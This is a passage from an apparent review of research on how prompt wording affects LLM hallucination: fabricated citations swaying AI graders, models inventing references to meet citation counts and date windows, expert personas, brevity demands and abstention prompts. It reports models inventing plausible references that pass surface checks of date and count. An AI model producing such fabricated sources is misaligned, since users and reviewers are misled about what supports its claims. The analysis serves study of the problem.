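| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 | 74.8 |

Only a test on the unaltered answers could show exactly how many errors the citations caused, but the first column is a rough substitute. A confident tone almost never misled Claude Opus 4.6 on questions from the same source, so the difficulty of the questions probably explains little of its drop to 78.8%. Invented sources seem to mislead these graders far more than confident wording does.

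The last column shows the results when Yin and colleagues changed only the prompt, warning the graders about authority bias before they compared the answers. All three graders improved. Asking a grader to review its own verdict afterwards also helped, but less. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the review corrected 28 and the advance warning corrected 62. In the review, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

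The test cannot show whether the grader became better at spotting invented sources or just more suspicious of all references. The invented sources were always in the wrong answer, so a grader that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. To tell the two apart, some pairs would need a correct answer with a genuine citation. Verma's experiment included sound citations, and some of those were also lost under the stricter prompt.

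### Citations placed in the prompt

A reference that a user demands also stays in the conversation, and the model rereads it before every later reply. Users may paste in references from elsewhere too. Researchers have tested how models respond when the question includes a claim with a citation.

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FalseCite, an early test that used only false claims. It presented 82,000 of them, alone or with an invented citation. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, hallucinated in 24.0% of its responses to the bare claims, 63.6% when the citation was chosen at random, and 61.0% when it matched the topic. These rates are approximate because GPT-4.1 labelled the responses, and it had been right only 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark.

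*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) also tests true claims. Its dataset, AuthorityBench, pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Adding a citation raised the hallucination rate, averaged over true and false claims, in all seven models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

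The average combines opposite effects in different models. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the rate by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and barely changed it in DeepSeek V3.2. The result for GPT-5.4 mini is the opposite of what Mao and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, so findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

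Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims in every model. It rose from 17.6% to 37.3% in GPT-5.4 mini, from 32.1% to 47.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 12.5% to 22.7% in Gemma 4 31B. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues describe this as deference to authority, but suspicion seems a better explanation for Llama, Claude and GPT. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, both true and false, when they came with one. These three models accepted fewer of both, as if an odd reference made them doubt the claim it came with. Such doubt helps with false claims but hurts with true ones, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the loss of 15.0 points on true claims outweighed the gain of 6.5 on false ones.

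Half of the references were odd because they came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 7.0% of the time when it received a legal claim with a legal citation, and 35.7% of the time when the citation came from another field. But citations from any field affected Claude Haiku 4.5 equally, so mismatched fields cannot explain its results. The journal's prestige had no consistent effect on any model.

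The scoring method leaves some doubt about both explanations. A small model, Qwen3-8B, gave each response a single yes-or-no label, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 1,500. But a single label does not distinguish a response that denied a true claim from one that accepted the claim and confirmed an invented source. The wording of the citation also mattered. In five of the seven models, opening the claim with "According to" and the name of a source was the most or second most harmful of the seven formats tested. In most models, a bare surname and year was the least harmful.

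## Reference lists written from memory

GPT-5 cited research in 19 of the 20 dental answers where the prompt asked for it, but the raters didn't look up the papers. Other researchers have checked references on a large scale by matching those in closed-book answers against databases of published work. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) also varied what the prompt required of the references, so its results show how much those requirements matter.

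The experiment used 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim, split equally among six areas, including medicine, the humanities and computer science. It tested Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-14B and LLaMA 3.1-8B. The last three date from 2024, so their absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between prompts may be less so.

The baseline prompt asked for one academic paragraph with exactly five citations. A second version also required every cited work to fall within a date window, which always ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years. A third asked for a survey of related work, sorted into three or four approaches, with eight citations. A fourth, which imitated the policies of some commercial writing assistants, told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined all three demands. The models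 wrote 17,443 references across 2,880 answers.

### Matching a reference to a real paper

A program looked up each reference in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. It then scored how closely the reference matched each record it found:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in the authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the journal or conference names, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 if the year is right, 0.5 if it is off by one, and 0 otherwise. The program labelled a reference Existing if its best score was at least 0.85, Unresolved if between 0.60 and 0.85, and Fabricated if it was lower or the search found nothing.

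Suppose a model gives the exact title, year and journal of a real paper but gets every author wrong. The score is 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, so the reference is Unresolved. If the authors, year and journal match but the title is only 30% similar, the score is 0.58 and the reference counts as Fabricated.

"Unresolved" therefore covers both garbled versions of real references and invented references that happen to resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand to test the labels. Of the 32 labelled Existing, 31 were real, so that label is dependable. Of the 35 labelled Unresolved, 4 were real, 15 remained unclear even after the manual check, and 16 were fabricated, so the Fabricated label misses many invented references.

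### Date windows and surveys

The table gives the percentage of each model's references that the program labelled Existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 5 citations | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Date window, 5 citations | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey, 8 citations | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claim to memorised documents, 5 citations | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
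| All three demands, 8 citations | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Multiplying these rates by the number of references per answer gives the number of real papers a user could expect in each answer. For Claude Sonnet, that is about 1.9 at baseline (5 × 0.381), about 0.6 with the date window (5 × 0.119), and 3.8 with the survey request (8 × 0.475). If the Unresolved references are real at the rate found in the hand check, including them would raise these figures to about 2.2, 0.9 and 4.1.

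The models almost always followed the date rule. Only 1.5% of Claude Sonnet's references fell outside the window, and no model exceeded 3% in any condition. The models also still gave five references per answer, so a user who checked only the dates and the count would rarely have found a problem.

A model can satisfy a date rule by writing a suitable year, whether or not it remembers a paper from that year. The rule also excludes most of the papers a model is likely to remember. Recent papers have had less time to be cited and discussed in the training text, and some appeared after training ended. Each list had to contain five references, so a model that could recall only one suitable paper still had to supply four more. Poor coverage of new papers in the databases could have exaggerated the drop, but probably not by much, because the hand check found only 2 real papers among 33 references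 labelled Fabricated.

The survey request asked for more references but allowed a wider choice of them, because a survey can cite the standard works on several approaches, while a question about one claim needs papers on that claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet improved because it had enough real references in memory to draw on, which the two small models evidently lacked. Qwen's rate fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, and more than half of its survey references were outright fabrications. GPT-4o's small decline could be due to chance.

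This explanation is plausible but untested, because the survey prompt changed the number of citations, the breadth of the topic and the kind of text at once. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet's average answer contained 3.8 references that the program could verify, up from 1.9, but also 4.2 that it could not, up from 3.1.

Telling the models not to claim access to training documents had little effect. LLaMA responded partly by leaving out DOIs more often, which made its references harder to trace. With all three demands, GPT-4o still wrote more than seven references in each answer, but produced about one verifiable reference in every 27 answers.

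The experiment used one wording per condition. All five prompts asked for citations, so it compares demands only with one another, not with a plain question. It also checked only whether the cited papers exist, so we don't know whether the 3.8 real papers Claude Sonnet cited supported the text around them.

### Recent papers and classics

Asking for recent research can lead models to hallucinate more references, even without a strict date range. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models included GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the largest systems of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. By Naser's measure, 55.0% of the references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% when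 it asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models did worse on recent advances, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

As with landmark court cases, famous papers are the easiest for a model to remember. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this in *GHOSTCITE*, which examined 331,809 references that 13 models wrote for 40 areas of computer science. The real papers that came up most often were well-known works such as Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". No real paper had a closely matching title for 27.6% of the references dated 2000 and 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of that rise may come from a tendency to give invented papers recent dates. Either way, a recent date is a reason to doubt a reference written from memory.

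Naser's rates for individual models seem to conflict with the rates for the two prompts, which are 55.0% and 74.1%. The model rates run from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and nine of the ten are below 55.0%. The overall rate was 41.7%, but it would have to lie between the two prompt rates if all the references had come from those prompts.

The likely explanation is another task, described in the appendix, in which the model received a list of candidate papers and picked the five most relevant. If the candidates were real, as seems likely, including these picks in the totals would lower every model's rate. Naser does not say that the totals include them, but the reference counts are consistent with it. Each model answered about 1,200 prompts that called for papers. If half asked for eight papers from memory and half for five from a list, a model would produce about 7,900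 references, and six of the ten models produced between 7,700 and 9,000.

GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references. If it picked five papers from every list, about 3,000 of its references came from those lists, and its 11.4% score is a poor measure of how well it remembers papers. Naser's comparison with the older GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.3% on 7,824 references, would then be misleading.

The rates by prompt overstate how many references were invented outright. Naser scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts anything below 80 as hallucinated. The title score depends on shared words, so a reference with the right authors and year but only half the words of the title gets 70 points and fails. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had a model with web search check 75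 references in that range, it judged 71 to be real. The gap between recent and influential papers is better evidence than the rate for either group, because Naser scored both groups in the same way.

### Longer lists and more reasoning

A user who wants a well-supported answer may ask for more references or tell the model to think step by step. Xu and colleagues tested both with models released between December 2024 and September 2025. Their prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible" references and told the model not to return an empty list. About half of the references the models produced were invalid, ranging from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

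The average rate of bad references stayed between 53% and 54% regardless of the list's length, so their number grew from about 5 in a list of 10 to about 16 in a list of 30. GPT-5 was the main exception, with rates of 44% for 10 references, 60% for 20 and 57% for 30.

List length mattered more for the nine open models tested in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 topics in computer science. The share of references with a correct title fell in every model as the list grew. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, it fell from 55.2% with 5 references to 43.1% with 10 and 34.4% with 15. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, which suggests that the models started with the papers they remembered best.

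Xu and colleagues never asked for fewer than 10 references, so they may have missed the steepest part of this decline. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested were also probably smaller and had fewer papers to draw on. In the survey condition, a longer list came with a higher success rate for Claude Sonnet, which suggests that length matters less than how many relevant papers the model remembers.

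Xu and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning and online search together, so the experiment can't show the effect of either one alone. The average rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and ten of the 13 models changed by less than four points. GPT-5 got 16 points worse. A working search tool should have helped, since the models could have looked the papers up. But the researchers accessed the models through an outside service and warn that its settings may not have activated each company's own search tools. The result is therefore weak evidence against search, and only slightly better evidence that extra reasoning does not supply missing references.

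Chen and colleagues found that training a model to reason could coincide with worse recall. In lists of 15 references, one of their three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got every detail right in 0.4% of entries, compared with 2.9% for a similar model without that training.

### Which details the models get wrong

When models write references from memory, they get the authors' names wrong more often than any other part. In lists of 15 references, no model that Chen and colleagues tested got the authors right more than 14% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest overall, gave the right authors in 13.1% of references, the right journal or conference in 38.6%, the right title in 40.2% and the right year in 40.6%. It got every detail right in only 8.0%.

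An author field usually contains several names, and the model can get any of them wrong, so some of the difference is expected. The low score for years is probably due to invented titles, since a year cannot be right if the paper doesn't exist. The other details tend to be wrong for the same reason.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of DOIs right, a higher share than for titles, while the other models did much worse on DOIs. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen had memorised many of them. However, their program looked up the DOI before the title, so a DOI belonging to another paper may have counted as correct.

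The researchers also asked for eight citation styles, including APA, MLA and Chicago. No style changed the error rate of any field by as much as four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Asking for APA style affects the order and punctuation of the details but not whether the model recalls them.

The errors Zhao and colleagues describe resemble those in the *Varghese* opinion, which combined real judges with another case's docket number. Models cited real journals for papers those journals never published. They also combined surnames common in a field into author lists that belong to no paper, and wrote titles that closely paraphrase real ones. Each detail looks right by itself, and a reader who recognises the journal or one of the authors may not check the rest.

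The reported rate of fabrication depends on which details researchers check, because some are harder to remember than others. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would count a reference with a real title and entirely wrong authors as valid, whereas Zhao and colleagues would score it at most 0.80. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found only 22% of Claude Sonnet 4's references invalid, while Zhao and colleagues could verify fewer than half of Claude Sonnet's in every condition. The two teams also asked for different things, so neither figure is a general rate for Claude.

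Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whether a given field of a reference was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. The model's activity therefore contains information about errors in each field, but the researchers found no common signal that a whole reference is invented.

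The researchers then switched off a few dozen artificial neurons associated with wrong authors. The share of references with correct authors rose from 17.5% to 23.7%, on a sample of about 100. This modest gain required changing the model's internal activity, which a user cannot do through a prompt.

### Answers that cite nothing

Naser included a control condition in which the ten models explained the same topics without being asked for references. None of the 3,030 answers contained citations. Naser concludes that citation hallucination is induced by the prompt and is not an intrinsic tendency of the models.

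The control prompts explicitly told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The result therefore shows that the models obeyed a ban, not how often they would cite without being asked. In the dental experiment, which neither requested nor banned citations, 5 of GPT-5's 20 answers contained them.

An answer without citations cannot contain a fabricated reference, but it can still misstate what researchers have found. Naser counted the citations in the control answers but did not check whether the explanations were correct. Banning citations may even make false claims harder to catch, because a reader who cannot find a cited paper in any database at least knows that something is wrong.

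For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser or stricter citation rules. They then checked the references against three databases. Stricter rules were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such rules led more often to unsupported claims.

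The experiment covered only 36 documents across four systems, too few to draw strong conclusions about any one system. But the pattern makes sense for a model that lacks the knowledge to back up what it writes. When prompted for citations, such a model would attach bad references to assertions it would otherwise leave uncited. The assertions are unsupported either way, though Davis and Mahmoud did not test whether the same claims appeared under both kinds of prompt. A direct test would hold the questions fixed, vary only the demand for references, and check whether each claim is accurate and each source exists.

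## Telling the model to be thorough, careful or expert

Many prompts that demand rigor don't mention sources. They tell the model to show its work, check everything twice or answer as a leading expert. Because the answers contain no references to look up, researchers mostly test these prompts on questions with known answers. These tests measure accuracy, not grounding, since a correct closed-book answer gives the reader no source to consult. Accuracy should still rise if telling the model to be careful draws out knowledge it already has.

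### Exam wording and everyday wording

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared two wordings of the same tasks on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. The exam-like prompts had headings like those of a marking scheme, asked for visible steps and set a careful tone. The everyday prompts casually asked for just the answer. The model worked without search or other tools and received both wordings at its Medium and High reasoning settings.

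On arithmetic problems such as long multiplication and converting numbers between bases, the exam wording added an average of 363 characters of reasoning at Medium and 296 at High. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at Medium (one more correct answer out of 50) and 12 at High (six more). A gap of six could easily be chance. The increase in reasoning on a problem correlated only weakly with the improvement in accuracy (0.07 at Medium and 0.27 at High).

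The exam wording also cut the share of answers that were just a number by about 40 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a loss of discipline, but the exam prompts asked for steps, so the model was partly following instructions.

Three smaller experiments used similar arithmetic problems. The table shows how much the first prompt in each pair added compared with the second.

| Prompts compared | Runs per prompt | Extra characters of reasoning, Medium / High | Extra correct answers, Medium / High |
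|---|---|---|---|
| Exam wording or everyday wording | 50 | 363 / 296 | 1 / 6 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps" or a brief final answer only | 24 | 1,296 / 1,111 | −1 / 2 |
| Praise for caution or praise for confidence | 24 | 547 / 546 | 0 / 3 |
| Exam headings in Urdu or casual English | 24 | 493 / 145 | 2 / −3 |

Telling the model that someone would review its reasoning added the most text and did little for accuracy.

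### Better formatting and uncounted failures

The code-repair task separated form from content more directly. The model received 19 short programs with bugs and had to return only a corrected version of each inside a marked block. At High, all 19 answers to the exam wording had the right format, compared with 14 for the everyday wording. But the same number of fixes met the content requirements under both wordings, 7 at Medium and 8 at High. The researchers checked the fixes by searching the text for expected patterns and never ran the code, so the content figures only approximate how many fixes worked.

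For the citation task, the exam wording required exactly three DOIs, numbered, with no hedging. The model met this requirement in 7 of 20 runs at Medium (35%) and 5 of 20 at High (25%). The everyday wording allowed up to three DOIs, or none if the model said it was uncertain. Nearly 75% of the answers to the everyday wording gave no DOI, and the scoring counted all of them, with or without DOIs, as correct.

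According to their methods section, Ahmed and colleagues used a program that only counted different strings in the format of a DOI. They did not look up the DOIs, which they list as future work, yet in their discussion they write as if they had measured how many led to a real publication. An invented DOI in the right format would have counted, so the task tests only whether DOI-format strings are present.

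The scoring rule also exaggerates the effect of the wording. According to the paper's figures, every answer to the strict prompt, which demanded three DOIs, contained either three or none. The model gave none in 65% of runs at Medium and 75% at High. With permission to abstain, it gave none in about 75% of runs. Permission barely changed how often the model abstained, but the rule counted abstention as a failure under the strict prompt and as a success when the prompt allowed it.

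Ahmed and colleagues describe the failures under the strict prompt as hedged attempts at citation, but an answer that expresses uncertainty and contains no DOI looks more like a refusal to cite. GPT-OSS-20B differed from the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which almost always supplied the number of references requested. Twenty runs of one model are too few to explain the difference.

### Praise for caution and demands for a straight answer

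In another pair of prompts, one praised the model for caution and the other for confident, concise answers. Ahmed and colleagues report four confident errors (wrong answers that contain no hedging and are not refusals) with the first prompt and eight with the second.

The counts are consistent with the accuracy and hedging figures only for the High setting. In that setting, the model gave 5 wrong answers out of 24 with praise for caution and 8 with praise for confidence. Confident errors therefore fell mostly because the model made fewer errors, and at most one error became a hedged or refused answer. With praise for caution, the model hedged four times, and at least three of those answers were correct, so its hedging did little to show which answers were wrong.

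Even these counts may be unreliable. In the experiment on reviewed reasoning, 9 of the 24 answers at Medium were wrong and none contained hedging, but the paper reports only two confident errors. The other seven would have to be refusals, which the paper doesn't mention.

A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong also suggests that hedging depends heavily on what the user asks for. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) describes 900 answers from GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging from 0 to 4. On opinion questions, the average fell from 1.59 for the plain question to 0.43 when the prompt demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". Inviting caveats raised the average on factual questions from 0.07 to 0.81. For example, one model added a note about atmospheric pressure when giving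 the boiling point of water at sea level.

The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct, and each model answered each prompt only once. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had left out the qualifiers because the user asked it to and that the result was misleading. A reader who saw only the first sentence would not have known that the prompt's wording had produced the certainty.

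### Expert personas

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give the model a role, often that of an expert. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether expert roles, or personas, improve accuracy. The questions were multiple choice, with 198 on graduate-level science from GPQA Diamond and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every question 25 times per prompt.

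On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline in any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). This gain could be chance, given how many combinations of model and persona were tested, and it seems unlikely that a child persona would improve physics answers when a physicist persona does not.

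On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave no significant gain in five of the six models, and the researchers found nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which became more accurate with all five expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8) with an engineering expert. Five gains in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show this improvement.

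The baseline prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment compared expert roles with another flattering description, not a bare question. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer about 42% of the time, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports larger losses in small open models. In its main comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short label such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a detailed description of the expert.

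They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, with another language model scoring the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows both results for the five models they studied in most detail. The R1 models are small models trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, none / expert persona | MT-Bench score, none / expert persona |
|---|---|---|
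| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 / 69.0 | 7.56 / 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 / 58.4 | 8.74 / 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 / 46.3 | 7.23 / 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 / 50.5 | 6.51 / 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 / 34.4 | 6.78 / 6.73 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model favor following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. But for the MMLU questions, a program recorded whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, and the models did not write answers. A persona could change those probabilities without changing what the model would write.

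With a persona in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A loss of knowledge would push the score towards 25%, not below it, so the persona probably disrupted how the model chose an answer letter. The persona for these questions was a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" rather than a social scientist.

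The same stand-in persona accounts for all of Qwen's loss. Qwen's accuracy fell only on social science and a miscellaneous category, where the researchers used the helpful assistant instead of an expert. It did not change on science and humanities questions, where the persona matched the subject. The table is therefore good evidence that personas can disrupt small models on this kind of test, but weaker evidence that expertise itself lowers accuracy.

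Demanding rigour did not always make the written answers on MT-Bench more accurate. The full mathematics persona told the model to double-check every arithmetic operation and called accuracy "your highest value". One question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones falls short. With the mathematics persona, it counted nine outcomes that fall short and got the answer wrong. Its average score on the ten mathematics questions dropped from 9.05 to 6.10, although most of the other models' scores changed much less.

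In the main comparison, expert personas raised the MT-Bench score for science questions by 0.60. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a more structured format that suited the grader, not to new knowledge, so the improvement may be only in surface form. They then trained models to imitate persona answers only on the questions where those answers seemed better, a method they call PRISM. This raised Qwen's MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left its MMLU accuracy at 71.7%.

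### Short answers and confident users

Asking for short answers can make a model less accurate, even if asking for thorough ones does little to help. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, in English, French and Spanish. Some questions treated satirical news stories as true. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model that answered "Italy" and described a secret agreement failed.

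The researchers compared neutral instructions with instructions to be brief, using several wordings of each. The instructions to be brief significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged all the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Dora (2025) attributes the result to the space a rebuttal needs, in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, an article from Giskard, the company behind Phare. "Italy" takes one word, while explaining that the story is satire usually takes a sentence or more. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "That story is satire" is also short. A request for a few words may instead lead the model to respond as it would to a quiz question, where the expected answer is a name.

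These results support not asking for brevity when accuracy matters. They don't show that asking for longer answers would help, because Le Jeune and colleagues compared short answers with the models' normal ones and did not test an instruction to be thorough.

In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues had the user present false or controversial claims either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models rejected or questioned the claims significantly less often when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. The Claude and Llama models and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect.

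A demand for evidence can be worded with the same confidence. "Cite the studies proving that this supplement works" presents the conclusion as settled. Schwartz's instruction to argue that bankruptcy suspended the time limit did much the same. "Does this supplement work, and what is the evidence?" allows for a negative answer. Phare did not test these wordings, but its results are a reason to prefer the open question.

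### Where longer reasoning helps

Instructions to reason at length have a better record on problems that a model can work out from the question. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. It can use each step it has written to predict the next. A model that answers immediately has to produce the first digit of 1,692 without those steps. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found gains from step-by-step prompts on complex reasoning in several settings.

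Reasoning models now do much of this without being asked. In the main arithmetic experiment, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 886 characters of reasoning at Medium and 729 at High even when the prompt asked only for the answer. An instruction to show its work therefore had less to add than it would for a model that answers immediately.

The experiments don't rule out some benefit. In the three English-only arithmetic comparisons, the more careful prompts produced no net gain at the Medium setting but 11 more correct answers out of 98 at High. Perhaps the careful wording helped the model make better use of the higher setting. But the three experiments used overlapping kinds of problems, and the Urdu headings produced three fewer correct answers at High, so the pattern is only suggestive.

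Hu and colleagues also found gains in the two R1 models, mainly on reasoning, coding and science questions from MT-Bench. On coding, R1-Qwen scored 5.10 without a persona, 6.55 as a software engineer and 6.33 on average across all 12 personas, which included a storyteller and a safety monitor. The particular expertise made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned in training. However, there were only ten coding questions, and the score without a persona had a margin of error of 1.2 points.

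In the Wharton experiment, however, expert personas did not significantly improve the accuracy of the commercial reasoning models o3-mini, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash on either test. Those prompts assigned a role but did not ask for longer reasoning, so the results do not rule out a gain from asking for it.

A factual question, unlike a multiplication problem, usually doesn't contain what the model needs to answer it. Reasoning can help the model notice an impossible date or conflicting claims, but it cannot recover a detail the model never learned. Combessie (2025) announced in *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)* that the benchmark now covered reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Giskard (2025) found that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier, although their scores on other tests had improved.

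## Allowing the model to say that it does not know

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid stating a false one. Prompts that let it say "I don't know", as Anthropic recommends, are meant to encourage this. When they work, the answer contains fewer claims than it otherwise would.

### Invented details in clinical cases

The best-known gain comes from medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six language models clinical cases that each contained an invented detail. Respan, a software vendor that summarises the experiment, reports that it used 300 cases and that the inventions included fake laboratory tests, physical signs and diseases. Omar and colleagues counted any elaboration on the invented detail as a hallucination. For example, if a case mentioned a history of "Harrow-Lind syndrome", which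 does not exist, a model that described the usual treatment for it would have hallucinated.

The models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average with default settings. With a prompt to use only validated information and admit uncertainty, the average fell to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, hallucinated in more than 80% of cases by default.

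Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, did not significantly improve the results. This makes sense if elaboration was already the most likely response. A clinical case that names a syndrome is usually followed by a discussion of that syndrome, so a model that chooses the most likely words more often will still discuss it.

The mitigation prompt supplied no medical facts, yet the models made fewer false statements. This is more than a change in surface form, because hedging alone should not have lowered the rate. A model that added "possibly" to its account of Harrow-Lind syndrome would still have elaborated on it. The models could apparently recognise some of the inventions but did not act on this by default. Of the five checks, the improvement was in truth, but the remaining claims had no more support from a source than before.

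Asking about things that don't exist also makes scoring easier. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) did this in 45 of the 100 orthodontics questions in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, and they point out that any substantive elaboration on something nonexistent is unsupported by design. Scorers therefore don't have to judge whether the details are medically plausible.

But every case contained something invented, so the result doesn't show whether the prompt also made the models wrongly suspicious of real information. Yin and colleagues' test of AI graders has the same limit. The models may have become just as reluctant to discuss rare diseases that exist, which only cases with real but obscure conditions would show. The prompt also combined a demand for validated information with permission to be uncertain, so the result doesn't show which had more effect.

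All six models are now old. Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up found a higher default rate for GPT-5 (65%) than for GPT-4o (53%), so a newer model is not necessarily less prone to this error.

### When a guess is worth making

Telling a model to admit uncertainty doesn't specify how uncertain it should be before it abstains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. They argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise the score.

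Their alternative tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t.

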